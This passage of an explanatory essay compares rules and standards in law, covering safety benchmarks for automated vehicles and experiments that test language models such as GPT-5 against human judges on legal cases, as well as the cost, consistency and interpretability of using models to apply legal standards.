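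Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a rate of one fatal accident per million hours of human driving. A car exactly that dangerous would have about a 37% chance of driving a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour, without a fatal accident. A clean record over that distance would therefore be weak evidence that the car was safer than a human driver.

Less serious crashes are more common, so measuring how often they happen takes less driving. The department cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reporting 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. But the department notes that the findings concern one company, and the London committee was unconvinced that American results would hold there.

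The department also favours its wording because a draft United Nations regulation would require safety at least equivalent to that of "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation is expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. Using the same benchmark would save developers from preparing different evidence for different countries, but countries could get the same benefit by sharing a more precise standard.

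The department's argument against a higher standard is weaker. It points out that nobody has defined "higher than careful and competent", but it also admits that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged from the call for evidence. If the lack of a definition rules out the higher standard, it should also count against "careful and competent".

The objections to a numerical target concern collisions, and most of them don't apply to behaviour that testers can measure directly. Testers don't have to wait for a crash to measure a car's following distance on a test track. The government could publish braking values and response times for the RSS formula, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted, or adopt a simpler figure. The Highway Code already advises drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads. At 30 metres a second that is 60 metres, almost the same as the shorter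 gap in the worked example.

Some respondents to the call for evidence similarly suggested a model that assesses how a car manages speed, space, surprises and the consequences of a mistake. Respondents also suggested that automated vehicles should respond faster than 1.6 seconds, which they said courts consider a reasonable response time for people.

A minimum gap would give developers and assessors the same number. But a gap set for motorways would be over-inclusive in slow, dense traffic, and one that assumed dry roads would be under-inclusive on ice. The government could reduce these problems by varying the gap with conditions and keeping "careful and competent" driving as a further requirement, as Montana kept a duty to slow down alongside its numerical speed limits.

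Other parts of driving have no obvious number to publish. CIHT gives the example of a road that narrows until two vehicles can't pass. Signs may give one of them priority, but human drivers also watch the other vehicle's position and progress to work out whether it will wait. A program can encode who has priority, but an assessor would still have to judge whether a car had driven carefully if it took its priority when an oncoming van was already halfway through.

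## Judges and language models given the same rules and standards

An assessor judging whether it was careful driving for a car to take its priority over an oncoming van could describe the scene to a language model and ask for a verdict. The model would answer without anyone first defining "careful" as a list of conditions. If its answers were also consistent, a computer could apply a standard that no programmer can write as code. Researchers have tested how close models come to this by giving them the same cases as judges and members of the public.

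### A car accident and two possible laws

Judges are less consistent than their reputation suggests, even when the law gives them a clear rule. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges a realistic file on a fictitious car accident and 50 minutes to decide the case. They tested whether the law influences judges' decisions, whether a rule does so more than a standard, and whether sympathy for one side matters.

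The judges had to choose which state's law governed the claim. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the people involved both lived in the other state. The choice mattered because one state's law capped the damages and the other's allowed full compensation. How a judge should choose depended on where the imaginary court sat:

```
IF       the court is in Wyoming
THEN     apply the law of the state where the accident happened

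ELSE IF  the court is in South Dakota
THEN     apply the law of the state with the most
         significant relationship to the dispute
```

Wyoming's instruction is a rule, which lawyers call *lex loci delicti*. South Dakota's is a standard because it doesn't define "most significant relationship". Klerman and Spamann also varied where the accident happened and which side the facts made more sympathetic. That produced eight versions of the case, and seven or eight judges decided each one.

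Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that the law mattered or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard, and no sign that sympathy made a difference. According to a summary of their article, about 77% of the judges in the Wyoming court followed the law, compared with fewer than half in the South Dakota court.

A habit could explain much of the gap between those two percentages, so they may be weaker evidence for rules than they appear. In an account that Lutzi (2023) published on a conflict-of-laws blog, Klerman and Spamann reported that judges who should have applied the standard tended to decide by the old fixed rule instead. Suppose that all judges ignore the law of the court they sit in, and that 60% always choose the law of the place where the accident happened while the other 40% always choose the law of the state where both people live. If the standard points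 to the state where both people live, 60% of the Wyoming judges will be right but only 40% of the South Dakota judges.

A better measure of the law's influence is how often judges in each court chose the accident state. In Wyoming, 77% did. In South Dakota, more than half did, assuming everyone who departed from the standard chose the accident state, so the difference was less than 27 percentage points. With about 30 judges in each court, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 points or more about one time in eight.

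In a draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) described the evidence that rules constrain more than standards as "stronger" than the evidence that the law matters at all. In the published version, they more cautiously call both weak. They also reported in the draft that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require the cap.

The experiment may exaggerate how often judges ignore the law. A federal judge normally has clerks to research a question like this, and an appeal court can correct the answer. But the Wyoming result is striking, because a two-line program would have followed the rule every time once someone had entered the accident's location.

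### GPT-5 takes the same case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tried on 31 federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to behave more like a human judge, but none worked.

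*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on Klerman and Spamann's car accident case. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every run, in both courts, and Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. By the paper's count, the judges had reached the correct result 52% of the time, only slightly better than choosing at random between Kansas and Nebraska.

In the Wyoming court, GPT-5 did what the two-line program would do, but it also found where the accident happened by reading the file itself. The South Dakota result is more interesting because GPT-5 was perfectly consistent under a standard that no program could apply without help.

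But a score of 100% depends on an answer key that someone has to write. Posner and Saran, following Klerman and Spamann, defined an error as a departure from the law. They acknowledged that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion that the standard gives. Under the "most significant relationship" test, a judge weighs several connections, including where the injury occurred, where the careless act occurred and where the people live. A judge who thought the scene of the accident mattered most might have weighed these connections unusually without making a mistake.

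If the answer key is right, the accident was an easy case under the standard, as an unheated apartment is under a duty to provide "habitable" housing, and GPT-5's score shows that it recognises easy cases. If the answer was open to argument, the score measures how well GPT-5 agrees with the researchers who wrote the key. Either way, the score does not show that a model can apply the standard in a hard case. The score may also be inflated, since drafts of Klerman and Spamann's article had been online for years and could have been in GPT-5's training data.

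Posner and Saran ended *Silicon Formalism* by asking whether models that follow the law without error are becoming better or worse judges than people, and did not conclude that models should replace judges. In *Judge AI*, they had leaned towards the view that models are worse. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that judges' apparent weakness is a strength because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran also reasoned that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a student.

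The comparison with students is not very persuasive, because experienced judges can be better than students at most of their work and still be worse at disregarding a defendant's likeable personality. Sympathy for a defendant is also different from an exception based on a law's purpose. The officer who arrested the mail carrier in *Kirby* would have had the same defence even if he had been unlikeable.

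According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner raised further doubts in an April 2026 lecture. He warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He also argued that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out much of what moves judges. That could explain why models are so formalist.

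### Law or justice, but not both

A judge who departs from a rule because it would produce a bad outcome usually gives the rule some weight first. A tenant who renews her lease a day late because she was in hospital has a better case for leniency than one who renews a year late because he forgot. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether language models also weigh the rule against the outcome. They ran six experiments with short written cases, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions.

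People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide justly, the models disregarded the legal rules. A model that behaved like this would turn away both tenants under the first instruction and ignore the deadline under the second.

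Other changes to the prompt mattered less. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people but barely affected the models. Telling the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making one, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. These models are more than a year old, but the perfect scores of the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the car accident show no sign that the tendency is fading.

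The instruction therefore switches the model between two of the legal systems that Schauer described. Where courts may not make unwritten exceptions, telling the model to follow the law is correct. Where courts may occasionally make them, neither instruction is right for every case, and a judge would still have to decide which one to use each time.

### The park rule, dogs and dirty feet

Justice covers more than a rule's purpose, so a model that ignores the first might still take account of the second. Hart and Fuller argued about wording and purpose using their own intuitions, but experimenters have since put similar cases to ordinary people. One story concerns a ban on wearing shoes in an apartment, which the owner introduced to keep the floor clean:

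| What the visitor does | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Walks in wearing dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Walks in wearing brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Walks in barefoot with very dirty feet | No | Yes |
| Walks in barefoot with clean feet | No | No |

The case of the new shoes is like Fuller's memorial truck, and the case of the dirty feet is like his man with the blanket. People judging whether each visitor broke the rule consider both its wording and its purpose.

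How much weight they give to each depends partly on how long they have. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, describe a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which some people had to answer within four seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds:

| Effect on the share who thought the person broke the rule | Four-second limit | 15-second wait |
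|---|---|---|
| Breaking the wording | +48 points | +66 points |
| Defeating the purpose | +39 points | +24 points |

Wording mattered more than purpose in both groups, which supports Hart, and it mattered most to people who had time to think. The quick answers give Fuller some support, since he thought that readers see at once roughly what a rule is for. But the people who waited also had to write a short justification, which may have pushed them towards the wording because it is easier to cite.

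Nunes and colleagues ran five experiments on 13 models to find out whether models judge such cases as people do. Earlier studies had found that models' judgments closely matched people's, but the stories they used were on the internet, so the models might have memorised the results. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new versions of stories about four rules, including a ban on vehicles in the park. In a story about a restaurant that bans dogs, for example, they replaced a naughty pet monkey with a squawking parrot. They gave either the published or the new stories to 115 people and to four models whose training had ended before the new stories existed. The people and the models rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the person in the story had broken the rule.

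Both wording and purpose affected every model's ratings, in the new stories as well as the old. Among people, breaking the wording raised the rating by 3.08 points in the old stories and 2.78 in the new ones. Nobody had predicted this drop, yet all four models also gave less weight to the wording in the new stories, which memorised answers could hardly explain.

A second set of models, chosen to be small and cheap enough for heavy use in legal work, showed the same pattern. Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. In every combination, the models' average ratings still correlated with people's, typically at about 0.91 and at worst at 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

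A high correlation can nevertheless conceal a disagreement about the case that matters. Here are some invented average ratings for the restaurant:

| Customer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Man with an unruly pet dog | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Blind man with a guide dog | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Man with a naughty pet monkey | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Man dining with colleagues | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings is 0.97, but most of it comes from the two easy cases at the top and bottom of the table. If a rating above 4 counts as a breach, the model's rating would ban the guide dog, but people's ratings would not.

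The models' ratings also varied less than people's. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, averaged 1.16 points for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the first four models, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of them. Nunes and colleagues had adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, to match the human spread as closely as possible. Even so, for some stories a model gave the same rating every time.

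These results seem to conflict with those of Posner and Saran and of Katz and Zamir, whose models followed the law rigidly. The results probably differ because the models were asked different questions. Nunes and colleagues told the models each rule's purpose and asked whether someone had broken the rule, rather than appointing them as judges and telling them to apply the law. A model that considers a rule's purpose when answering that question may still ignore a litigant's hardship when acting as a judge.

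Whoever states a rule's purpose in the prompt is also doing part of the interpretation. The park ban may not mention a purpose. A silent electric car looks harmless if the prompt writer adds that the council wanted quiet, but it looks like a plain breach if the writer adds that the council wanted to keep out traffic. The model could apply either purpose consistently, but the prompt writer would have chosen that purpose for the council.

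### Nay's reversal of costs

If models can apply standards even roughly as people do, they may change the relative costs of rules and standards. Kaplow explained that, for people, a rule costs more to make than a standard but less to apply. John Nay argued in *Law Informs Code* (2022) that AI reverses part of this. Teaching a model a standard and checking that it has learned it is expensive, but applying the standard afterwards is cheap. Writing rules for a machine is also expensive, because the author has to foresee every situation that might arise. A standard learned from many past decisions can extend to situations that nobody listed.

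Suppose that a rule and a standard cost the same as in the earlier break-even sum, and that a model can replace the hearings. Checking the model costs $500,000, and each answer costs $1. After *n* cases, the totals are:

```
Rule:                             1,000,000 +   100 × n
Standard applied at hearings:        50,000 + 5,000 × n
Standard applied by a model:        550,000 +     1 × n
```

The model becomes cheaper than hearings at the 101st case and is cheaper than the rule for any number of cases. At these prices, a legislature would have little financial reason to write a rule.

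The $500,000 checks have to be repeated when the developer replaces the model, just as lawmakers have to revise a rule when circumstances change. If the model is replaced every year and only 80 cases arise in a year, checking alone costs $6,250 per case, which is more than a hearing.

It is also hard to know what to check a model's answers against. For South Dakota's standard, Posner and Saran had an answer key for one accident. A government that wanted to check a model on a thousand difficult accidents would have to pay judges to decide them, and the judges would disagree. It could adopt the majority's answer, but then it would be settling cases that the law had left open and paying for much of the work of making a rule. Nay's argument is strongest where a standard has produced many similar decisions that hardly anyone disputes.

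### Same facts, different model

The savings also depend on a case getting the same answer whichever model the court buys. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, found that models gave different advice about "efficient breach", in which a company breaks a contract and pays compensation because it will still come out ahead. Some lawyers regard a contract as a promise the company should keep, and others as a choice between performing and paying. On identical cases, one model advised breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time.

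Telling models to act as attorneys also made some model families more willing to advise a breach and others less willing. In *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, a post on the same study, Rizner concludes that choosing a model is itself an exercise of legal judgement, and suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI name a "model of record" in advance.

These are questions about what a client should do, and a model may be steadier on what a legal text means, though there is some evidence of instability there too. In one experiment, Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had only four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. A model cannot follow either instruction, because it takes the same time to produce its one-word answer either way. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not respond to the instruction, but two other models did. When someone had broken only the wording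 of a rule, Gemini Pro found a breach 54% of the time under the four-second instruction and 70% under the 15-second one. All four of the newer, smaller models also responded in some way.

Nunes and colleagues treat a model as having mastered the concept of a rule if the reminder doesn't change its answers. On that view, Gemini Pro's answers were less competent, even though they partly resembled those of people who really were in a hurry. For a court, a 16-point change caused by a sentence with no bearing on the facts is a serious fault. Letting models reason for longer made no detectable difference to most of them. It led GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 to give more weight to purpose, whereas people given more time had relied more on the wording.

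Some judges have already asked models what ordinary words mean. The University of Chicago Law School reports that a federal appeal judge asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. The researcher Chen tested whether models could stand in for an ordinary reader, using more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, she found that models do not currently interpret texts as people do. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that consulting a model does not remove a judge's discretion, because finding an ordinary meaning itself requires discretion. In the trampoline case, for instance, the judge had to choose a model and phrase a question, and could have asked about "improving a garden" instead.

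### When models agree with one another

A court could try to avoid relying on any one model by asking several and trusting the answer they share, but that answer can miss a reading of the rules that a trained examiner holds. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam, using the same official marking regulation. On some answers, one examiner read the regulation differently from the other two. On those answers, 22 of the models gave marks at or near the majority's, three gave marks between the two readings, in a gap the regulation does not address, and one came close to the minority's marks without consistently reaching them.

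Three leading models agreed with one another much more than the examiners did, scoring 0.77 against 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Someone who saw only the models' marks would think the regulation was clear, because they would miss the examiners' disagreement, which was the evidence that it was unclear.

The majority and the models may both have been right about the Thai regulation, but agreement doesn't establish that, just as it wouldn't for inspectors who always passed a nursing home. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed with one another more than human graders did on how comprehensive the reasoning was (0.41 versus 0.09), but each model's grades correlated weakly with the human consensus. The weak correlation is partly due to the human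 graders, who agreed so little that their consensus is a poor benchmark.

Treating the average as correct can make uniformity look like accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence that judges gave. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, which the study takes as a sign that models can sentence more accurately. If three judges gave an offender 12, 24 and 60 months, the average would be 32. A model that chose 30 would be two months from the average, while the judges would be 20, 8 and 28 months from it. But if the first judge had noticed a good reason for leniency, 12 months would be the right sentence, and the model would be 18 months from it while the second judge would be 12.

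The study calls the average a conservative benchmark and accepts that nobody knows the correct sentence. Its result still shows that models could reduce the injustice of a sentence depending on which judge an offender gets. Katz and Zamir also regard consistency as generally a virtue, but they discuss its drawbacks. One is that if every court used the same mistaken model, there would be no conflicting decisions to give an appeal court a reason to look at the question.

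### Is the model an encoding?

A computer can execute a model with a fixed prompt and settings, but it is hard to establish which legal norm the model implements. Anyone can open the speed limit program and see whether the programmer typed 70 or 60. In a model, the equivalent of that line is spread across billions of numbers, and if Posner is right about the model's stated reasons, prompting it for an explanation may not reveal the norm.

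Where the law is a clear rule, testing can partly make up for this. If a model decides 300 varied accidents under Wyoming's rule without a mistake, its true error rate on similar accidents is probably below 1%. Running the same accident 300 times would show only that it gets that accident right. A model that passed the varied test could behave as a faithful encoding, in that it gives the law's answer in every case tested. But two lines of code would be a better choice, because they do the same job and a lawyer can check them by reading them. The model would be more useful for finding the place of the accident in the file and passing it to the code.

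Under a standard, testing fails for a more basic reason. The model's answers can match the law's in easy cases, but in hard cases the law has no answer until a judge gives one. A model that always answers therefore adds decisions that the law does not contain, so it is not a faithful encoding. Inspecting the model would not change that. If engineers could print out every weight that GPT-5 gives to the scene of an accident and the parties' homes, they would have a readable rule, like a programmer's formula for a reasonable speed in Montana, but South Dakota's courts would not have adopted it.

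A model could instead refer hard cases to a judge, as the two-list version of the park program does, but it would have to recognise them first. Disagreement between several models, or between several wordings of the prompt, is a reasonable warning that a case is hard, but the Thai essays show that agreement is not a reliable sign that a case is easy.

A legislature could also make a particular model's answers binding, as it could with a speed limit shown on a dashboard. The standard would then become a rule in Kaplow's sense. People could find out what the law required by asking the model, whereas Stanko had no way to find out in Montana. But they could not read the law or point to the part they thought was wrong. Replacing the model with a newer version would also change the law in ways that nobody had voted on or could list.
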